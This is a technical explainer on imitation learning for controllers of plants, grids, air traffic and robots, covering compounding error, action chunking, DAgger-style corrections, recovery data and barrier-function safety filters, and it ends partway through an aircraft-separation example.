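In a hypothetical cooling plant, the water temperature deviates from its usual course by x. If nobody intervenes, the plant removes 10% of any deviation at each step, leaving 0.9x. The operators kept x so close to zero that their records hardly show how they would have responded to a larger deviation. A network trained on these records has almost no error on them, but its response to a deviation might push the temperature a further 0.2x in the same direction. Each step would then turn x into 0.9x + 0.2x, or 1.1x, so the deviation would grow by 10% per step.

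A deviation of 0.01 degrees then grows to 1.2 degrees after 50 steps. By the same formula it would reach 138 degrees after 100 steps, though the equipment would hit its limits long before that. The plant was stable on its own, but the network made it unstable through a flaw that a test on the operators' records would barely detect.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this exponential growth in errors can be unavoidable. It distinguishes plants that settle on their own from those that need constant correction.

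For any learning method that produces only "simple" policies, there is at least one plant, stable both by itself and under the expert's control, on which the error grows exponentially with the length of the run. A simple policy chooses its action from the current state alone and responds smoothly to small changes in that state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. More sophisticated policies can avoid this exponential growth.

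If the plant may be unstable without the expert, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case, whatever its network design or training algorithm. Developers therefore have to change the data. By contrast, Simchowitz and colleagues note that the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the run when actions come from a fixed list.

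These are worst-case results about specially constructed plants, so they don't show that any particular cooling plant or car will behave this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread out enough. The most skilled operators' records may therefore be the least useful for avoiding it, because these operators keep the plant so steady that it seldom needs correcting. Removing inconsistent demonstrations could also make the data less varied.

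### When the learner cannot represent the expert

A learner can fail for lack of data or because no setting of its network would reproduce the expert. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, present evidence that the second cause may matter more in long runs. In their experiments, a simple two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid had to walk or run in simulation. The expert received the exact state of the body, while the learner received only the last three camera images, which may not show everything about that state.

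The researchers varied the length of the runs from 50 to 450 steps and measured how far the learner fell short of the expert per step, adjusting for how well it predicted the expert's actions. With behavioural cloning, this shortfall grew strongly as runs became longer, a sign of compounding error. It grew less when the expert also labelled states that the learner had reached.

Foster and colleagues found that length had little effect in similar tasks, but their learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that this ability may be a more fundamental difference than the amount of data. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because it comes from comparing two studies. Learning from images is also harder in other ways, so imperfect training could have caused some of the error.

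They also prove that a clone can't always make up for missing information. In one constructed system, the state changes completely at random at every step, and the sensor gives a misleading reading with a small probability δ. Earlier readings contain no information about the current state, so a longer history doesn't help the clone. The gap between the best possible clone and the expert grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps, until it reaches its maximum. If the state instead changes in a fixed way, each new reading helps correct the earlier ones, and a clone with a long enough history can do almost as well as the expert.

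An autonomous controller can recover some of the information missing from its inputs, but not all of it. Aircraft follow fairly regular paths, so it can often work out a missing speed from earlier positions. It cannot work out from those positions that the neighbouring sector has just telephoned the operator.

Some experts are also easier to copy than others. Song and colleagues trained several experts on a version of the task that randomly disturbed the body's movements, with a different amount of disturbance for each. Experts trained with stronger disturbances than those in the test produced better clones than the expert trained under test conditions. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. They suggest that these experts act more similarly in similar states, so a clone that is slightly wrong about the state still chooses nearly the right action. An operator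 who leaves wide margins may be easier to copy for the same reason.

### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot controllers now use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before observing the state again. This often raises success rates, which is surprising because a controller that observes the state less often has fewer chances to correct its errors.

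Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to stability. In the cooling example, suppose the network predicts ten corrections at once, each 30% smaller than the one before because the recorded deviations died away quickly. If the deviation starts at x, the predicted corrections are 0.2x, 0.14x, 0.098x and so on. The table shows the deviation as a multiple of its starting value.

| | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
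|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| Network decides at every step | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 |
| Network commits to ten steps at a time | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

A network that chooses an action at every step keeps responding to the deviation it has just enlarged. If it instead chooses actions in chunks of ten steps, its corrections shrink almost to zero by the end of each chunk, which gives the plant time to settle. In this example, chunks of six steps are long enough to stop the growth, but chunks of five are slightly too short.

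Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for plants that are stable without control. The policy's predictions imply a model of the plant, and the policy must also be stable in that model, even if the model is inaccurate. If the chunks are long enough, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and the policy, and longer chunks reduce the error little further.

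To test this, the researchers used a difficult robot-arm task called Tool Hang. They trained networks on 100 runs by an expert, a trained policy that saw the full state and always chose the same action in the same state, so hidden information could not explain the results. The networks predicted action sequences of different lengths, and the researchers varied how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out before observing again. Carrying out slightly longer sequences greatly raised the success rate, while predicting longer sequences had less effect.

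Chunking helped on the arm, which was stable because a low-level controller moved it to each commanded position. But it had disastrous results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable without control, because errors grew while the policy carried out each chunk of actions without using new observations.

#### Two rival accounts

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026) that chunking mainly makes up for the policy's short memory. Many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators remember what they have been doing.

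Suppose a demonstrator always waits ten steps before reaching for an object, and the camera image doesn't change during the wait. A policy whose only input is the current image has no information about how long it has waited, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to waiting another step. If it always takes the most likely action, it will wait forever. A policy that chooses fifteen actions at a time and carries them all out will get past the pause and start to move.

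Zeng and colleagues compared automated experts that chose actions from the current state alone with experts that also relied on the past. In four simulated tasks, policies trained on these experts saw two frames, predicted fifteen actions and carried out between one and fifteen of them before looking again. When the expert used only the current state, success generally fell as the policies carried out more actions between looks, and looking after every action worked best. On one task, attaching a table leg, the researchers also reduced compounding error by adding an expert's corrections to the training data, but this changed the best number of actions between looks much less than changing the type of expert did. Once policies had a long enough history, carrying out several actions between looks no longer helped, and the policies that reacted fastest performed best.

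These results conflict with the Tool Hang experiment, where chunking helped even though the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues trained on relatively little data, which would make compounding error worse, whereas Zeng and colleagues used at least 200 demonstrations per task. Second, the Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made its recorded actions depend on the past. No one has directly tested either explanation yet.

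Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that a policy can get much the same benefit without committing to a sequence of actions in advance. They trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The policies predicted a demonstrator's action best from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that human reactions are delayed. Policies that chose one action at a time from an earlier observation succeeded at least as often as policies that used chunks.

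They also describe a benefit they call implicit ensembling. A policy that predicts twenty actions at a time learns to predict an action from a fresh observation, from one that is one step old, and so on up to nineteen steps old, so it works like a group of twenty policies. In all their settings, including real robots, the researchers matched the performance of chunking by choosing the age of the observation at random for each action. In many settings, training a separate group of policies with different delays worked better still.

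The three accounts are partly compatible. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but found that a delay was often enough. In the cooling example, if the network sets each correction from a reading five steps old, the correction is only 0.034 times that reading instead of 0.2 times, so the deviation shrinks. Zeng and colleagues also accept that compounding error matters, and mainly dispute how much. Their findings may apply better to controllers trained on large logs of human decisions, since operators rely on memory and plans. But the longer history they recommend can also lead to causal confusion.

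#### What commitment costs a supervisor

Zeng and colleagues report that some leading robot policies commit to their planned actions for between half a second and a second before taking in new information. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. An air traffic system that made a decision every five seconds and committed to six decisions at a time could go 30 seconds without new information. In the crossing example, the aircraft can get more than 5 miles closer together in that time.

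Commitment also complicates a supervisor's corrections. Suppose the controller has planned to turn B left now and back onto its route later. The supervisor sees a problem and has A climb instead, but the controller still carries out the rest of its plan, which was based on the earlier situation. A designer can prevent this by making the controller cancel its remaining actions and decide again after any intervention. The controller should do the same after a large unexpected change in the state.

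Some methods compromise by shortening the action sequence when the policy is less confident. Others add a faster component that adjusts the planned actions between observations, though Zeng and colleagues point out that most of these can make only small, local changes. A supervisor who needs a completely different action still has to wait for the slower policy.

Committing to a sequence of actions does have one advantage for supervision, because the controller can display the sequence in advance. The supervisor then doesn't have to predict the next few actions, and only the start of each new sequence can be a surprise. This helps only if the supervisor has time to read the sequence and can stop it.

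### Three kinds of gap

Errors start to compound when the learner drifts into states that are not in the demonstrations. These states are often close to recorded ones, such as when B turns four minutes late, and an expert could say what to do in them. Additional ordinary demonstrations help somewhat by reducing the number of initial mistakes, but demonstrations from the states the learner drifts into help more directly.

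Rare events leave a different gap, because they can happen however well the controller behaves. An engine failure during a conflict does not result from the controller's earlier decisions, so recording what to do after the controller's own mistakes will not cover it. Even a long log may miss it. An event absent from 1,000 days of records could still happen on up to 0.3% of days, or about once a year, at 95% confidence. Such an event also has almost no effect on average agreement.

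Even events that appear in the data may be too rare for a network to learn. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) found that their networks chose uncommon actions even less often than the experts did. This bias may help on ordinary days but is a disadvantage when only an unusual action will work.

Changes in the plant or network after recording leave gaps even in a log that was once complete. An operator may close a power line for maintenance, add a generator or redraw a sector boundary. Some of these changes create states that are not in the log, while others change the right action in states that look the same as recorded ones. For example, if two air traffic sectors agree on a new level for handing over aircraft and the agreement is not part of the state, the controller will keep sending aircraft to the old level, and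 a method for detecting unfamiliar states would not detect the problem.

### A grid with different lines out of service

In a 2025 study, De Jong and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on the simulated grid from their earlier work. They trained networks on the expert programs' decisions for the intact grid and for six versions of it, each with a different line out of service. They then tested the networks on two versions that were not in the training data, each with another line out of service.

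The researchers compared three designs. The plain network receives all the measurements as a fixed list, in which a disconnected line appears as zeros. The other two represent the grid as a graph, with a node for each generator, load and line end, and pass information along the links between nodes. Losing a line changes the links, but the network applies the same calculation to those that remain. One graph design includes only the current connections, while the other also links equipment on different busbars of the same substation, which the controller could connect by switching.

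The table gives averages over five networks of each design. For comparison, the researchers also trained the fuller graph design on the two unfamiliar outages (last column). In the grid operation tests, a random outage removed one of the lines for four hours, twice a day.

| | Plain network | Graph, current connections | Fuller graph | Fuller graph, trained on these outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
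| Agreement with expert, familiar grids | 76.6% | 73.0% | 78.5% | not tested |
| Agreement with expert, unfamiliar grids | 34.7% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Days completed with unfamiliar outages, network alone | 83.7% | 86.1% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Same, with each action checked in simulation | 87.9% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Same, with N-1 program taking over at overload | 94.5% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

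A controller that did nothing completed 54.2% of days with the unfamiliar outages, the greedy program 86.3% and the N-1 program 93.1%. Doing nothing completed only 46.6% of days with the familiar outages, so the unfamiliar ones were easier to survive. Comparing a network's results between the two sets would therefore understate the harm from unfamiliarity. The comparison with networks trained on the same outages is fairer.

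In that comparison, the fuller graph network failed on 12.0% of days when the outages were unfamiliar, against 7.3% for the same design after training on them. Letting the simulation-based N-1 program take over at overload reduced these rates to 4.6% and 1.5%, so the network trained on the outages still failed less often.

When the grid changed, the plain neural network lost more than half of its agreement with the expert, while the fuller graph network lost about a sixth. A graph lets the controller reuse what it has learned about one line when another fails, so developers can prevent part of the loss without new data. Preventing the rest took examples from the changed grid. De Jong and colleagues had about 42,000 of these for training, which a program can produce in hours. Human operators would need far longer, and the changed grid would have to run under another form of control in the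 meantime.

The networks also matched the experts less often in some familiar grids. The plain network matched the expert 94.5% of the time when every substation was in its default arrangement, but 61.3% of the time when at least one substation had its equipment split between the two busbars. The controller splits substations to relieve overloads, so its own actions tend to take it into states where it often does not match the expert.

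The test covers only two missing lines on a small grid, and the experts were programs. A new substation or a large change in power generation could be harder to handle. But the results suggest that predictability can suffer more than competence when the grid changes. With the unfamiliar outages, the plain network still completed 84% of days, though the lines were out for only part of each day. However, a supervisor who could predict the expert's action 90% of the time would be guaranteed to predict the plain network's action in only 25% of the unfamiliar states tested, down from 67% of the familiar ones.

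## Collecting demonstrations in the states the controller reaches

If a clone leaves a conflict alone for four minutes, it then needs to know what an operator would do so late, and operators who always acted on time left no record of that. One remedy is to run the clone, see which states it gets into, and ask an expert about them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in 2011 and called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

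1. Record an expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and store the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert name the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy. After the last round, test all the policies and keep the best one.

In the crossing example, the first clone might reach a state in which aircraft A is 15 miles from the crossing point and aircraft B is still flying straight. The usual turn of 15 degrees would barely keep them 5 miles apart. An operator might answer "25 degrees", and the next clone would learn from that answer.

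Ross and colleagues tried this with a human player as the expert, on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more of the player's own laps didn't reduce the falls, because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger and one new lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

The DAgger experiments also included Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a policy cloned from its play had no example of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the program then supplied the actions that would free Mario. Letting the program take some of the actions in early rounds helped slightly, probably because the data then contained fewer near-identical records of Mario standing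 against a wall.

### What DAgger guarantees

Each round's policy reaches states that it has not trained on, so its error there may be high. Let eᵢ be the error of round i's policy on the states it reached itself. Let ε be the error of the single policy that best fits the states from all N rounds together. For suitable training methods,

(1/N) · Σᵢ eᵢ ≤ ε + γ

where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. At least one of the N policies must be no worse than their average, so at least one has an error of about ε on its own states. The uTε limit on extra cost requires that error rate, so it holds for this policy, with a constant added. As before, u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert then takes over. In theory the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, but the kart's laps had about 1,000 steps and 15 rounds were enough.

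If an error cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then T²ε, no better than the bound for plain cloning. Once two aircraft have come within 5 miles of each other, an expert's label cannot restore the lost separation. Labels from the minutes before can still make the error rarer, but the policy has to reach those situations during training, and some of its runs will end in a loss of separation.

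The guarantee is also weak if no available policy fits the collected states well. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a car that comes to a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. If a poor first policy takes the track, most of the expert's labels will be about driving on mud. A policy that copies those labels has a low average error even if it goes the wrong way at the fork. The paper constructs a case in which DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies however much data it gets, while plain cloning finds the better one.

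That case depends on a very limited choice of policies. In their tests on 100 random grid worlds, DAgger clearly beat cloning when the learner was too simple to represent the expert, and otherwise the two did about equally well. This fits Song and colleagues' view that compounding error depends heavily on whether the learner can represent the expert.

### Finding an expert to ask

DAgger needs to be told a good action for each state the policy reaches, but a historical log records only what operators did in the states they reached themselves. The developer therefore needs live operators or a program that can compute a good action. Unless someone can safely step in when the policy makes a mistake, the developer also needs a simulator to run it in, such as a digital twin of an airspace sector.

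A computed expert can label many states quickly. De Jong and colleagues' slower grid program takes 4.7 seconds per decision, so it could label 10,000 new states in about 13 hours. A person who needed 30 seconds for each would take 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. But a controller trained on the program's decisions learns to act like the program in the unusual states where a supervisor most needs to predict its actions, and knowing how operators behave would help the supervisor less there.

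Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, faced this problem with a fixed set of test pilots' recordings. They took the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates during each manoeuvre and used a conventional control program to reproduce them on a simulated F-16 at other speeds and altitudes. This produced 39,480 samples from 56 simulated flights. The method assumes that a pilot would rotate the aircraft in the same way in all these conditions, which the recordings cannot confirm.

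### Labelling without being in control

DAgger poses a different problem for live operators, who must name actions without seeing their effects. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, for comparison, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts. To label an attempt, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. Policies trained with the extra demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained with the labels.

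The robot's attempts partly explain the difference, because they led to states that required awkward moves such as backing up. But the labels were also inconsistent. Five of the students gave new demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Labelling may be easier in air traffic control, where one instruction lasts for minutes, than in a task where people constantly adjust their movements based on what they see.

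In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that sharing control can be worse still. When the expert's command takes effect at some steps and the policy's at others, the expert feels a lag between turning the wheel and the car's response. People tend to overcorrect for this lag, as pilots sometimes do when their attempts to steady an aircraft make it oscillate.

Human-gated DAgger lets the policy drive a car until a human supervisor decides that it is getting into trouble. The supervisor then takes over completely, brings the car back to a safe position, and returns control. The new training data consists only of what the supervisor did while in control, so the supervisor is also the operator.

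Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the methods started from a clone trained on 10,000 of a driver's actions and then went through five rounds of retraining. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the driver had the least control, while the human-gated version kept improving. They then tested each method for about a kilometre in a real car with simulated obstacles. The clone had one collision and left the road six times, ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and human-gated DAgger did neither. By one statistical measure, human-gated DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to the human driver's than ordinary DAgger's was. They acknowledge that the road test was far too short to support firm conclusions, and warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't recognize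 danger and react quickly.

### Asking only when it matters

Human-gated methods require someone to watch all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead has the system decide when to hand control to a person. It does so when several separately trained copies of the policy disagree enough to suggest that the state is new, or when it estimates that the policy is likely to fail. The user chooses roughly how often this should happen, such as in 1% of steps. The person keeps control until the policy's proposed actions are close to theirs and the estimated risk of failure has fallen.

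On a simulated task of picking up a ring and threading it over a peg, a controller trained only by behavior cloning succeeded in 24 of 100 trials. Human-gated DAgger succeeded in 57 and ThriftyDAgger in 73. Removing either ThriftyDAgger's test for new states or its test for risk lowered its successes to 49. However, people took about twice as many actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger as with Human-gated DAgger (43.6 against 20.3), so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

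Ten people then supervised three of these simulated robots at once in a comparison of four methods. SafeDAgger hands over control when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the person's, and LazyDAgger modifies SafeDAgger to produce fewer and longer handovers. With every method except the human-gated one, participants also played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help. The table gives averages per session.

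| | Human-gated | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times a person took control | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Actions by the person | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Average robot idle time (steps) | not measured | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

Participants reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest that watching three robots at once was hard and that SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions were annoying. An operator with other work to do would presumably feel the same.

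The robots in this study could stop and wait for help, which makes the results better than they would be in some other jobs. In air traffic control, aircraft keep flying while the supervisor finishes another task and works out what is happening. A system there would have to hand over control well before the supervisor needed to act, so it would have to detect problems earlier than ThriftyDAgger does.

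### Making recovery examples from ordinary driving

Long before DAgger, driving researchers had found ways to get recovery examples without asking anyone for more labels. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van using 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. He warned that a network trained on a person's driving would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake.

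Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* solved this in 1990 by altering real camera images. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, which showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. It also corrected the steering label so that the van would head for the same point on the road as before. If that point were 20 metres ahead, for example, an image shifted as though the van were 1 metre too far right would get a label about 3 degrees further left. The network learned to follow a road from about five minutes of a person's driving.

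The shifted images covered only the errors that Pomerleau had anticipated. On one dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

In another method, the person makes the recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration, so the expert has to keep correcting small errors. The noise should resemble the mistakes the trained policy will make. The researchers therefore train a policy on a few ordinary demonstrations, measure how its actions differ from the expert's, and generate noise with the same pattern, scaled up or down. If the policy's steering is usually accurate but its braking is erratic, they add most of the noise to the braking commands.

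Four people used this method to teach a robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded 49% of the time when trained on ordinary demonstrations and 79% when trained on demonstrations with noise. Doubling the noise setting reduced this to 72%, perhaps because the people found the noise hard to cope with. In a simulated walking task with a computed expert, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran while collecting data received over 80% less reward than the expert. This difference matters a great deal if the data has to come from a real plant. The noise also spreads out the expert's data, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth under that condition.

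#### What more driving data did not fix

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) tested whether a large enough log of expert driving would make it unnecessary to collect demonstrations in the states the controller reaches. The work, done at Waymo, used about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received an overhead map of the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles, so it didn't have to learn perception. Trained only to imitate this driving, it could follow lanes and stop at red lights in simulation. But when a car was parked at the side of the road, the network either got stuck behind the car or, about half the time, hit it. When the researchers started it off-centre and at an angle on a curve, it did not recover in any of the 20 trials.

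They then altered the recorded paths by keeping each path's start and end, moving its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, changing the heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth curve through the result. The second half of the curve shows how to get back on course. These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve for no reason.

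With the altered paths, the car recovered in half of the off-centre trials. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, which the expert's never did, so the researchers added penalties for both. The penalties made little difference until the researchers gave imitation less weight. In one version, they ignored the expert's path for a random half of the training examples. That model recovered in all 20 trials, hit the parked car in only 10% of cases, and later drove a real car. It drove better than the plain clone in these tests but predicted recorded human driving on ordinary roads less accurately.

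It also had new faults. In two of the trials with a slow car ahead, it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. This would have surprised a supervisor who expected it to wait, as the human drivers in the log presumably did.

### Recent results with corrections

Robotics researchers now use corrections routinely, and the gains are large. *I3L* (2026) compares adding ordinary demonstrations with adding the same number of corrections on eight tasks for mobile robots. The starting policies' average success rate was 25.6%. Another 100 ordinary demonstrations raised it to 58.3%, while 100 corrections, collected over four rounds of human-gated DAgger, raised it to 93.9%, with every task reaching at least 90%. The comparison matches the number of recordings, not the hours spent collecting them. Corrections may take longer per recording because someone has to watch the robot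 until it goes wrong.

Other researchers try to make recovery data easier to obtain. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as a separate skill and has people demonstrate it deliberately, alongside corrections and complete demonstrations. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people set up failures and fix them with their own hands while a camera records from their point of view. This method yields more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as operating the robot remotely. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) builds corrections for states that the demonstrations cover poorly, trains the policy on them, and then checks the new policy for remaining gaps.

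The people making the corrections can fail too. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), a person operating a robot remotely completed a precise insertion only about 40% of the time at the default control setting. A setting that turned large hand movements into small robot movements raised the success rate. A developer can throw away a failed demonstration and ask for another, but a failure that happens while the policy is running is hard to reproduce, so the person may get only one chance to correct it.

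These tasks suit the method because a robot can try again after dropping something. An air traffic controller or grid operator would have to make most corrections in a simulator, and the autonomous controller would then learn the simulator's errors too.

### Retraining and the supervisor's expectations

Each round of corrections produces a new controller, and correcting how it handles one kind of conflict can also change how it handles others. Suppose a supervisor predicts 90% of the first version's actions, and each of four rounds changes the action in 5% of states. If the supervisor's expectations stay the same, their accuracy could fall as low as 70%, even if every change was an improvement. Any update can cause this compatibility problem, but DAgger updates the controller repeatedly by design.

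The supervisor who made a correction has some idea of what will change, but colleagues on other shifts don't. They may also disagree with the correction, because air traffic controllers solve the same conflict very differently. Developers can limit the disruption by doing many rounds of correction in a simulator and releasing only the final version.

The timing of corrections also affects how odd the resulting behaviour looks. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares policies trained on corrections that people made just after an error with policies trained on corrections made just before one. In 120 successful runs of each kind, the policies trained on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for those trained on early corrections. A robot that backs away from an object it was about to grasp correctly may still complete the task, but someone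 watching would reasonably think something had gone wrong and might take over.

As the controller improves, supervisors also get less practice at predicting its mistakes. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the driver made fewer corrections because the car now seldom needed them. By then, most of the errors the driver had seen came from earlier versions of the controller.

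## Adding rules and physical limits to a learned controller

Extra demonstrations and corrections make a learned controller's mistakes rarer but can't rule out any particular one. The training loss doesn't include the rule that aircraft must stay 5 miles apart, so even a well-corrected clone may let two aircraft get closer than that. Designers can write such limits as domain constraints and enforce them regardless of what the controller has learned.

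A controller must never breach a hard constraint, however much it would gain by doing so. It may breach a soft constraint, but either each breach is penalized or the average is limited. In the crossing example, 5 miles of separation is a hard constraint, while keeping detours short is a soft one. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) gives the usual mathematical form, in which each breach has a penalty and the policy's expected total penalty must not exceed a limit *d*. If penalties are never negative and *d* is zero, the constraint is hard. With any higher limit it is soft, and a controller can stay within the limit on average while still behaving dangerously. For example, if it is allowed one breach per 1,000 hours, it could break the rule every time in a situation that comes up once per 1,000 hours.

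### Where to put a rule

The simplest method is to delete forbidden actions from the controller's list before it chooses. In the crossing example, the half-trained network gave a probability of 0.40 to no instruction, 0.20 to climbing A, 0.30 to turning B and 0.10 to descending A. Suppose one rule forbids ignoring a predicted conflict and another forbids the descent because a third aircraft occupies the level below. Deleting those two actions and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives the climb 0.40 and the turn 0.60.

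Deletion can also help a supervisor predict the controller. If the controller draws its actions from these probabilities, the lowest expected log loss a supervisor can achieve falls from 1.28 to 0.67. To reach 0.67, the supervisor has to know the rules and see that the level below is occupied.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) takes the deletion of options much further. An air traffic controller can normally choose from 72 headings, in steps of 5 degrees, and about 20 levels. The paper's prototype, Agent Mallard, chooses only lanes, levels and speeds, because it works in a planned type of airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes. The lanes on either side of a route are 7 miles apart, so aircraft that stay in them keep their lateral separation without further instructions.

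Deletion works when a rule can be applied to each action on its own, but many rules concern what happens after the action. For these, a designer can add a penalty during training, which must be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose one policy saves 2 miles per conflict by leaving less room, and loses separation once in 1,000 conflicts. If each mile saved is worth 1 point and a loss of separation carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the average penalty is only 1 point per conflict, so training favours the risky policy. The penalty would have to exceed 2,000 points for training to favour the safer one.

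Some training methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the policy exceeds its limit and lowering it otherwise. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that the result depends on the penalty's starting value and that the penalty can oscillate. The penalty applies only during training. The finished network tends to avoid breaches, but this may not extend to states that were absent from training.

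A planner enforces limits while the controller is running by searching for the best sequence of actions that stays within them. A learned policy can supply the plan from which the search starts. Kent and colleagues point out that sector boundaries are easy to express as limits, but air traffic controllers' preferences for standard flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres are extremely hard to express as an objective for the planner to optimise. A plan can therefore satisfy every limit and still look erratic to a person. Operators' records contain many examples of the style they prefer, so it makes sense to have a learned policy propose actions and explicit rules check them.

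### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant. De Jong and colleagues added a simple one to their grid network, and its only substitute action was to do nothing. More elaborate filters calculate which action to substitute.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, set out the standard version. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state, known as a control barrier function, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each step, the filter permits only actions for which

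next h ≥ (1 − γ) · h

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If the learned action passes, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter substitutes the permitted action closest to it.

For two aircraft, let *h* be their separation minus 5 nautical miles. At 9 miles apart, *h* is 4. With γ = 0.25, the next *h* must be at least 3, so the next separation must be at least 8 miles. The steps after that may bring them to 7.25 miles, then 6.69, getting ever smaller as the separation approaches 5.

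*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves in one line that a system that starts safe stays safe if every step satisfies the rule. After *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, and because 1 − γ is positive, this lower bound never becomes negative.

The choice of γ determines how early the filter acts. The table starts from 9 miles.

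| γ | Smallest separation after one step | Smallest separation after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 miles | 5.0 miles |
| 0.5 | 7.0 miles | 5.1 miles |
| 0.25 | 8.0 miles | 5.9 miles |
| 0.1 | 8.6 miles | 7.4 miles |

At γ = 1, the filter checks only that the next state is safe. As γ approaches zero, it becomes what *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls a "damped, early-intervention supervisor".

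### What the guarantee needs

The proof assumes that every safe state has at least one permitted action. The crossing example violates this assumption within seconds if *h* is defined as separation minus 5.

Suppose the learned controller does nothing, the filter can only turn B, and each step lasts six seconds. The filter doesn't intervene until the aircraft are about 9 miles apart and less than a minute from their closest approach. Flying straight on would then bring them to 7.97 miles, below the 8-mile minimum. The nearest permitted action is to turn B 4 degrees right, which gives 8.00 miles. On the next step, the separation has to be at least 7.25 miles, and the smallest turn that achieves this would put B 30 degrees right of its original heading. An airliner at this speed turns only about 1 degree per second at an ordinary angle of bank, so B can't turn the other 26 degrees in time,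 and the filter has no permitted action left.

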